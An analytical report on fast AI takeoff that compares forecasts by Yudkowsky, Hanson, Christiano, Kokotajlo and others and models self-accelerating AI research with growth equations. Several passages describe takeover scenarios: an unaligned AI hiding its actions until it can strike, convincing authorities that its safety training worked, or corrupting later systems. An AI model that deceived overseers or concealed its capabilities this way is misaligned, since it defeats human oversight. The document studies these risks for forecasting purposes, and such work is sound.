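# Fast AI takeoff and the claim that its early phase is decisive

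## What a fast takeoff is and what a decisive early phase means

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Estimates of how long that would take range from minutes to centuries. The short estimates mostly rest on the idea that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up the development of their own successors. Some forecasters also think the early phase of such a takeoff would determine everything after it, including who or what ends up in charge.

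The idea of a fast takeoff is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before 2000. Good favoured building it, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early, though he added the proviso that the machine be docile enough for people to keep it under control.

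Good's argument leaves out speed. If each machine needed five years to build a successor one per cent better than itself, all his premises would still hold, but there would be no intelligence explosion. He also started from a machine already far above human level, so his argument skips the progress from human level upwards, which is the part that matters for takeoff. Later writers tried to fill the gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky treated it as a question about growth rates, asking how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become smarter. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson objected that loops of tools improving one another are common and usually run out quickly.

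Good's loop, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones, is usually called recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It covers cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. An AI system may modify its own files or build an entirely new system. The gains may explode, multiply the speed of progress by a fixed factor, or fizzle out. So if a company announces recursive self-improvement in this sense, we can't tell from that alone whether a takeoff will be fast.

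"Intelligence explosion" has a narrower meaning in current work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on the version driven by software alone, called a software intelligence explosion, in which progress comes from better algorithms, data and research processes on existing hardware. A developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

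### How fast is fast

The best-known time scales come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace summarised them in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), her notes for an online reading group. In a fast takeoff, AI passes from human level to radical superintelligence in minutes to days. A moderate takeoff takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one.

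Other authors draw the line elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote in 2014 that a fast takeoff might last months, weeks or days, and they counted one lasting years as slow. In LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, an entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, a "hard" takeoff can take anywhere from minutes to months. People who expect the same four-month takeoff could therefore call it moderate on Bostrom's scale, fast on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, or hard on LessWrong's.

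Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length because length limits what anyone can do about them. The time available to respond is therefore a better test than the calendar, and this report calls a takeoff fast if it is too quick for rivals and institutions to respond while it is happening. By this definition, the same takeoff can be fast for one responder and not for another. A year may be plenty for a laboratory a few months behind the leader, but it is probably far too short for a legislature, since legal safeguards can take years to establish, as Chan and colleagues point out.

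A fast takeoff can pass through every intermediate level of ability, with no sudden jump, and still be over before a parliament has finished passing a bill. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

### Growth that speeds up

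Forecasts of takeoff rely on a few kinds of growth that are easy to confuse. The table shows an imaginary index of AI capability that starts at 100 and grows in four different ways.

| Month | Linear: plus 10 points a month | Exponential: plus 10% a month | Faster than exponential: plus 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on | Singular: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
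| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 | 133 |
| 6 | 160 | 177 | 577 | 200 |
| 9 | 190 | 236 | 3,352 | 400 |
| 11 | 210 | 285 | 14,079 | 1,200 |
| 12 | 220 | 314 | 30,974 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each month. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the amounts get larger while the doubling time stays the same. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage itself rises. Many economic models of self-improving AI use an equation in which all faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth. He uses the example of rising percentages to correct the common mistake of assuming that all faster-than-exponential growth is singular, and shows that plenty of growth is faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

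The last two columns grow very differently. In the singular column, the first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks, and infinitely many doublings fit into a single year. Yet at month 11 its value is still less than a tenth of the value in the neighbouring column, and anyone measuring the two processes in month 9 would have wrongly judged the other one more explosive. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity in this way. A singular model describes only part of the curve, and something it leaves out must take over before the date at which it reaches infinity.

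Whether growth is linear or exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord is right to find this troubling for AI in general, where nobody has agreed on a natural scale. A claim of "faster than exponential" growth means little unless its author specifies what is growing.

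A fast takeoff does not require the progress curve to take any of the exotic shapes, since the old curve could just be compressed in time. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and then left it at that speed, the world would get a decade of human-paced progress every year.

### Two meanings of "decisive"

A decisive early phase here means an initial period of capability gain so large and fast that it determines the later course. It might determine either of two things, which much of the literature conflates.

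In the technical sense, early gains are decisive if they push the improvement loop past the point where it accelerates by itself. Bostrom's nearest concept is "crossover", the point beyond which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. In his model, as Grace lays it out, the speed of improvement equals the effort put into making the system smarter divided by the difficulty of doing so. After crossover the system supplies most of the effort, so each gain in ability raises the effort behind the next gain. Improvement still won't accelerate if the difficulty rises as fast as the effort.

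Grace's example shows how far an ordinary feedback loop is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5% of their working time. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, a negligible gain. If Google's products instead organised all of its employees' work, a 10% gain in all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and the loop would begin to matter. For AI, the strength of the loop depends on how much of the research AI systems really do, and how much of the remaining work holds up the rest. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

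Early gains are decisive in the strategic sense if they settle who or what is in control. The standard term is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a position of superiority sufficient for an agent "to achieve complete world domination". Whether a technology provides that advantage depends on the opposition. One that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

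The agent could also be an AI system, rather than a company or a state. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could give one unaligned AI system (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) the chance to corrupt all later systems. The early phase would then determine what is in control, even if the laboratory involved had no lead over anyone else.

Either kind of decisiveness can hold without the other. For example, the loop might pass the point of self-acceleration in three laboratories within a few weeks of one another, while their methods leak out. The early gains would then have decided the pace of progress but left power roughly where it was. Chan and colleagues count this kind of spread among the things that could preserve checks on power. They add that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or hacking long before it does in general, which would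 give everyone else more time.

A leader could gain a permanent advantage without an intelligence explosion. If progress became ten times faster but the speed-up never fed on itself, a rival six months behind on the same path would trail by five years of progress at the old pace. In a military technology, a gap that large might largely determine who prevails. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued for a similar possibility in 2019 in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Evidence against an intelligence explosion is therefore not automatically evidence against a permanent winner.

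### The argument in five steps

Put together, the case for a fast takeoff with a decisive early phase runs as follows.

1. AI takes over AI research. AI systems come to do most, and then nearly all, of the work of designing, training and testing their successors.
2. The loop speeds itself up. Each generation adds more research effort than the rising difficulty of new ideas uses up, so progress accelerates without more people or more computing hardware.
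3. Nothing stops it before the gain is large. Shortages of computing power or data, slow experiments and tasks that resist automation start to bind only when AI is already far beyond human ability.
4. The gain arrives before others catch up or respond. Rivals cannot copy the methods in time, and governments cannot intervene in time.
5. So the outcome is settled. Whoever or whatever holds the lead at that moment can turn it into control, and keep it.

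Later sections test these steps one at a time. If the first three hold, the early phase is decisive in the technical sense. The last two extend the argument to the strategic sense. They require evidence about how quickly ideas spread and how states behave, which growth curves don't provide.

Few people now dispute Good's premise that a machine better than humans at everything would also be better at designing machines. Grace, who broke the argument in Bostrom's chapter into ten steps, thought the most controversial step came earlier, before the system drives most of its own progress. Bostrom's argument requires either that growth is already explosive in that period or that the crossover point is close. Grace did not think her reconstruction of the argument held, and she asked readers whether she had failed to do it justice. In the five-step version, her doubt falls between steps 1 and 2.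 AI might do a large and growing share of the research for years while speeding up progress only somewhat, much as hiring more people does in a laboratory.

Step 5 adds the assumption that a lead in AI ability converts into power over the physical world. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time. A laboratory could win the race described in steps 1 to 4 and then spend years waiting for factories while its rivals catch up.

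## Which forecasts depend on a decisive early phase

Some well-known forecasts of AI takeoff depend on a burst of capability gain in the opening months that settles what follows, while others would hold without one. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether the forecast would still hold if early gains never made the improvement loop accelerate by itself, and whether it would hold if those gains put nobody in control.

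### A fast, local jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the forecast that depends most heavily on the early phase. In his debate with Robin Hanson, which began in 2008, he predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", nicknamed "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes him defining "fast" as weeks or hours and "local" as happening inside one project while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky used the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a scenario in which a small team adds a few deep insights of its own to the published research and builds an AI just smart enough to reprogram itself.

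*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out the technical side of the forecast by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The counterpart of k for AI is the return from using gains in intelligence to make further gains.

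He sketched three cases. If k is below 1, progress fizzles. Millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one would, and life carries on much as before. If k is slightly above 1, AI does a growing share of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up gradually, which he described as roughly Hanson's view. If k is well above 1 and each round is short, the result is an explosion. The AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals access to more computers, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. By the time those easy gains run out, it is clever enough to design molecular machinery and order the parts from laboratories by email.

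Yudkowsky expected the explosion for two reasons. First, human evolution did not seem to need exponentially more selection for each further step in intelligence. Second, humans have never been able to use what they gained from farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. Both reasons suggest that k might be high, but they don't measure it, and he acknowledged that nobody understood the possible designs of minds well enough to calculate it.

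The strategic side needs further assumptions, because a high k does not by itself keep the gains in one place. Yudkowsky argued that it would be very hard for AI systems with different designs to exchange what they had learned or use one another's improvements. He also thought that computing power mattered much less than algorithms, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. On that view, a basement project could overtake the world without anyone noticing. If progress needs huge amounts of hardware, the project has to acquire it, which takes time and attracts attention.

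*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judged that events had gone against Yudkowsky on both points. That weakens the claim that takeoff will be local more than the claim that it will be fast. Laboratories that share a design and fill large data centres could still have a k above 1, but any one of them would be unlikely to be the only one.

### Growth without a winner

Hanson expects dramatic change, though he is easily mistaken for someone who expects little. He has forecast that the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double every month to every year once software copies of human brains can do the work of people. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about who gets the gains.

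Hanson bases his case on history. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he counted only three occasions in the last few million years on which growth rose suddenly and stayed high: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. The gains were more evenly spread each time. Humans displaced their closest rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained some advantage from its early start in the Industrial Revolution but, as Hanson said in the 2011 debate, it didn't take over the world. He thought all three transitions came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. He called this evidence useful but weak, which is fair, since three cases will fit many trends.

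Hanson also explained why he expected a small team to fail. In 2008 he imagined a company, UberTool, that improves its own tools in secret until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and set out to use its tools to build better tools. Engelbart saw what was coming long before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

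Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better software did not give Engelbart's engineers better brains. For him, the key factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that keep competitors close together, such as leaks, shared standards and reliance on one another's supplies. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added some of his own, but the two disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI, which is partly an empirical question.

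A decade later, Hanson (2023) summarized the argument in *What are reasonable AI fears*. He wrote that three things are rare: very uneven jumps in technology, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader on the EA Forum objected that the first two look correlated, since an AI able to improve itself would probably also produce a fast and uneven jump. The objection doesn't address secrecy, but if it is right, multiplying the three small probabilities would underestimate the chance of all three occurring together.

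Hanson's forecast does not depend on a decisive early phase. He expects growth to rise because factories can manufacture labour, which doesn't require any one machine to pass a threshold of self-improvement. The gains spread through trade and copying, so the forecast doesn't require a single winner either. In 2011 he still gave a local intelligence explosion a small chance and said he was glad that someone was working on it.

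### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned the gradual view into a testable prediction that world output will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so even the intermediate stage Christiano predicted would be far outside historical experience.

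The four-year doubling must be "complete" in the sense that it ends before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise any one-year doubling in a growing economy would meet the criterion, because that year also lies inside a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

Suppose growth is 3% one year, and then 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% in the next five years. Output multiplies by about 2.2 over the four years before the 100% year, so Christiano would count this as a slow takeoff. Suppose instead that growth stays at 3%, rises to 30% for one year and then jumps to 100%. Output then grows by only 42% in the four years before the jump, which makes the takeoff fast. "Slow" is a misleading word for the first path, because only five years separate ordinary growth from an economy that doubles annually.

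Christiano's argument depends mainly on the effects of weaker AI systems. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, he reasoned, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world, with almost the same rate of growth and military capabilities. Developers would also have a financial incentive to build the weaker system first. If a developer could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that merely transformed it, and collected six months of enormous profits.

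So by the time the strongest system arrives, its owner's rivals have systems that are nearly as good, and governments have watched the change for years. An AI that would conquer the world of 2018 would by then be only a small improvement on existing systems.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, and before that, AI that helps a little. He did expect runaway growth, but as a continuation of an acceleration that has been under way for much of economic history, with AI as a faster step. His forecast therefore includes a loop that speeds itself up, but no early phase that decides the outcome. Unremarkable first months of AI-driven research would not count against it.

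He is less confident in the view than his reputation suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He also acknowledged that nuclear weapons were the biggest historical exception to his rule.

### Ordinary growth until the end

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line. He rejected its picture of a fast takeoff, in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000%. He mainly expected that growth "stays at 5%/year" until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so there might never be a year of very fast growth.

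Part of his reply was about the gap between what AI can do and what it is allowed to do. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour rather than a day changes little if trials and approvals take most of the time. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road and planners can stop robots from building houses, but a hostile superintelligence would ignore such rules. He added that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait, because it would be caught if it acted, while one that could hide everything might strike. A small gain in ability could then produce an abrupt change in behaviour after a long quiet period.

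Yudkowsky also attacked the step from "almost as good" to "almost as much impact". He argued that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% of its transactions. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so large and easy gains in those abilities lay unused. AI companies, he argued, are selecting for usefulness and would pick up such gains as soon as they appeared. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that a modest change to a brain can open up many fields at once. He is right that this is possible, but that doesn't justify his near-certainty that the same thing will happen in AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* found Christiano's answer strong enough that the comparison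 should carry little weight.

His sharpest example was the first nuclear reactor. He said that there was an almost critical pile before the critical one, "one hour earlier." Multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are nearly identical but lead to completely different results. If 1,000 neutrons multiply by those factors in each round, then after 100 rounds there are about 905 neutrons with the lower factor and 1,105 with the higher one. After 10,000 rounds, the reaction with the lower factor has died out and the other has about 22 million neutrons.

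The history of that reactor, which he told in detail in 2013, only partly supports him. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi had his team withdraw a control rod in steps. The neutron count rose and levelled off each time, until the last pull took k to 1.0006. The count then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold over 14 doublings, before the team shut the pile down. This growth took that long only because uranium releases about 0.6% of its neutrons after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken 1.4 seconds.

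Crossing the threshold was decisive in the technical sense, because it determined whether the reaction in Fermi's pile would keep growing, but each round took long enough that people could still stop it. For AI, the equivalent delay is the generation time, which is how long one round of the improvement loop takes, from one system to the successor it helps build. The prospect of an "almost critical" AI arriving an hour before a critical one is frightening if a generation takes minutes, but much less so if each generation needs months of training.

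*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* raised a different problem with the reactor analogy. Neutrons escape from a reactor, but improvements to an AI don't leak away in the same way, so any system that can keep improving itself is "critical" in some sense. The important question is whether each breakthrough arrives sooner than the last, which depends on the two quantities Bostrom compared, research effort and difficulty. Yudkowsky's forecast requires effort to grow much faster than difficulty, and the reactor analogy cannot show whether it will.

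### A point of no return before growth rises

Daniel Kokotajlo has a separate objection to using economic growth as the measure. He asks when the point of no return comes, meaning the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI progress drives both growth and the point of no return, but there is no obvious reason for them to arrive together.

He gives several reasons why growth might come second. Speeding up the whole economy requires designing and testing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which could take years. A political or military takeover can be quicker, and he notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. An AI that is expensive to run can't replace millions of workers, but a single copy costing a million dollars a day might be affordable as the power behind a political faction. A hostile AI might not even have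 to seize power if it could convince the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for further precautions were paranoid.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output did not pick up much until around 1850. If a slow takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution at high speed, as Christiano has suggested, the equivalent of colonial conquest might come before the rapid growth. One critic objected that figures for world output do not show what was happening in the leading countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, which was already very fast by earlier standards. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. The objection does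 not refute his general point, but it suggests that tracking the leading country or companies would give more warning than tracking the world total.

His argument requires that something settle the outcome early, which he presents as a real possibility without claiming to have shown that it is likely. It doesn't require a self-accelerating loop, and in some of his scenarios nobody even takes control. For instance, persuasive AI might damage public reasoning so badly that societies can no longer deal with the dangers.

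### Smooth but decisive, fast but undecided

An early phase can be decisive even if progress is smooth, though people often infer otherwise. Kokotajlo describes a case in which a government requisitions a country's large computing centres and scales up existing designs until it has a human-level AI. The system costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, so it hardly affects the economy, but it predicts people well enough to neutralise its opponents. The point of no return therefore passes before most of the economic growth takes place. The supply of chips and the remaining restrictions on the AI then hold back growth, so world output rises in stages and doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which is a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion.

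Capability can also rise at a steady rate and still surprise everyone. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from about 66 to 200.

Smooth progress rules out a decisive phase only if weaker systems also become widely available early and a small advantage in ability brings only a small advantage in power. Christiano has a reasonable case for the first condition, because companies that want revenue have a reason to sell weaker systems early. His case for the second is weaker, because he has to extend it from ordinary products to weapons, deception and politics, where coming a close second can be worth very little.

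A fast start also doesn't imply a decisive early phase, and it might not even settle the technical question. If AI research tools raised an index of capability by 50 points in their first month, by 25 in the second and by half the previous month's gain in each month after that, the total gain would never reach 100 points. Hanson's storms of mutual improvement between tools usually level off in this way.

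Even if the acceleration sustains itself, there can be several winners or none. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could well set off a software intelligence explosion. Their argument depends on decisiveness only in the technical sense, because they did not claim that one party must win. It would fail if returns to automated research turned out to fall off quickly, a finding that would barely weaken Hanson's position.

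A forecaster who expects a fast takeoff to end with someone taking control must also assume that the gains stay in one place for long enough and that they convert into power. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that incompatible AI designs would keep the gains from spreading and that molecular machinery would turn them into power. People who repeat his conclusion today often leave out these assumptions.

The table shows which kind of decisiveness each forecast needs in order to hold.

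| Forecast | Expected course | Needs early gains to make the loop self-accelerating? | Needs early gains to settle who or what is in control? | Assumption that carries most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One AI pulls far ahead within weeks or hours | Yes, or a similar jump from a new general ability | Yes, usually with the AI itself in control | Gains are large, quick and stay in one project |
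| Hanson | The whole economy grows much faster, with gains widely shared | No | No | Progress consists of many small innovations that spread |
| Christiano | Growth passes through about 19% a year before it reaches 100% | No, since the acceleration is already under way | No | Slightly weaker AI has almost as much impact |
| Kokotajlo | A point of no return may come before growth rises | No | Yes, though in some cases nobody takes control | Influence can change hands faster than an economy can grow |
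| Eth and Davidson | Better software alone may set off an intelligence explosion | Yes | No | Returns to automated research stay high enough |

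## When AI research done by AI speeds itself up

Eth and Davidson's forecast depends on automated research adding effort faster than new ideas get harder to find. Most attempts to work out whether it would start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to model the productivity of a whole economy. Economists have since used it for progress in computer hardware, farming and medicine, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure the returns to research. For AI, the equation gives a simple condition under which progress speeds itself up and, with estimates of its parameters, a rough timetable.

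### The equation

Let A be the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by the computing power the software needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods match last year's results with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. Let E be research labour, counted in effective researchers. In the version that Chan and colleagues use,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to think about:

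growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

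A fixed team therefore makes slower and slower percentage progress, and steady growth takes more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in every area it examined. Doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth stayed exponential only because research effort rose enough to offset its falling productivity.

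For the growth rate to stay constant, E^λ must rise in proportion to A^β, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. Bloom and colleagues call this ratio the returns to research effort, and most authors write it as r. The chip figures give a rough estimate of r. If density doubled every two years for four decades, it doubled 20 times, while an 18-fold rise in researchers is just over four doublings. That puts r at nearly 5, so ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. The figure for labour alone would be lower, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which, as Chan and colleagues point out, also pays for equipment.

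### When software supplies the researchers

If AI did all AI research, better software would create more researchers, which doesn't happen when chip designers improve chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with time limits of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's.

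Now suppose that A measures how efficiently AI systems run. If A doubles, the same chips can run 40 million researchers. E is then proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k, and the growth equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r is above 1.

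If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer. AI systems would still be improving their successors in that case, but more and more slowly unless someone added chips or people. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

The feedback could be strong because an AI workforce can grow quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that, even at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

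### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

In a worked example, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.39. Both values are averages of the central estimates for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

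The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double the efficiency of AI training. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

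The table compares this case with two others that start at the same pace. The last column swaps the values of λ and β, which gives an r of 0.72.

| Doublings | Software quality | Months taken, r = 1.39 | Months taken, r = 1 | Months taken, r = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the start | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 times | 10.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 14.1 | 22.5 | 41.5 |
| 7 | 128 times | 16.1 | 31.5 | 81.7 |
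| 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 40.5 | 150.7 |

If r is 0.72, nine doublings take twelve and a half years, and after about eleven years progress has slowed to a tenth of its original pace. It never stops completely, but it slows too much to be called an explosion.

The 17-month figure should be treated with caution because the model's growth is singular, with A reaching infinity in month 19, less than two months after the tenfold mark. The ninth doubling takes only 16 days, much less time than developers now spend on a large training run, which is why Ord thinks models of this kind leave out something essential.

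Progress accelerates or not depending on r, the ratio of λ to β, but the timetable also depends on the difference between them. Jones did not allow λ to exceed 1. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β is 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They think the data are too thin to estimate the two exponents separately and hope that the ratio is more reliable. If it is, the claim that progress would accelerate is better supported than the claim that it would take 17 months to become ten times faster.

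### How high is r?

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research labour by counting the papers published in each field each year, and output by using earlier estimates of how quickly better software had cut the computing power needed for a given result.

Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each field. Erdil and colleagues show that estimating all the unknowns in Jones's equation takes at least four measurements of A at different times. Ho and Whitfill therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of plausible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. With so little data, the starting range still strongly influences the answer.

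Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend well below 1, while the lower end of the interval for language models is just above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares some of these results with Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer chess and with a new estimate that relies mainly on the cost of running AI systems.

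| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) |
| Language models, training efficiency | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
| AI systems, mainly running efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

Chan and colleagues conclude from Ho and Whitfill's figures that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they stress how limited the data are. Their conclusion fits the central estimates in those three fields. However, the central estimate for chess is below 1, and chess has much better data on output than the other fields because the ratings of chess programs provide a series of measurements over time. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, but it is still a concern that the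 field with the best measurements gives the least support for an explosion.

Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's growth since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. They gave computing power about two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. On those numbers, research input grew slightly faster than output, so r is about 0.96. They add that if progress needs more computing power as well as more labour, all their estimates might have to be divided by three, which would put them all below 1.

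### Where the estimates could be wrong

The most worrying error is that these estimates may credit software with progress that came from growth in computing power. The two rose together throughout the period the estimates cover, and some software improvements only help on large machines. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, saves a lot of computing power in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could no longer find the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware makes available, so past data would overstate r.

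This error might be large. Davidson compares two estimates of how quickly image-recognition software became more efficient. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of ability fixed and so avoided much of this error, found a doubling every 16 months. OpenAI's rate is 44% lower. Because r is roughly the growth of output divided by the growth of input, a correction of that size would reduce the computer vision estimate of r from 1.26 to about 0.71.

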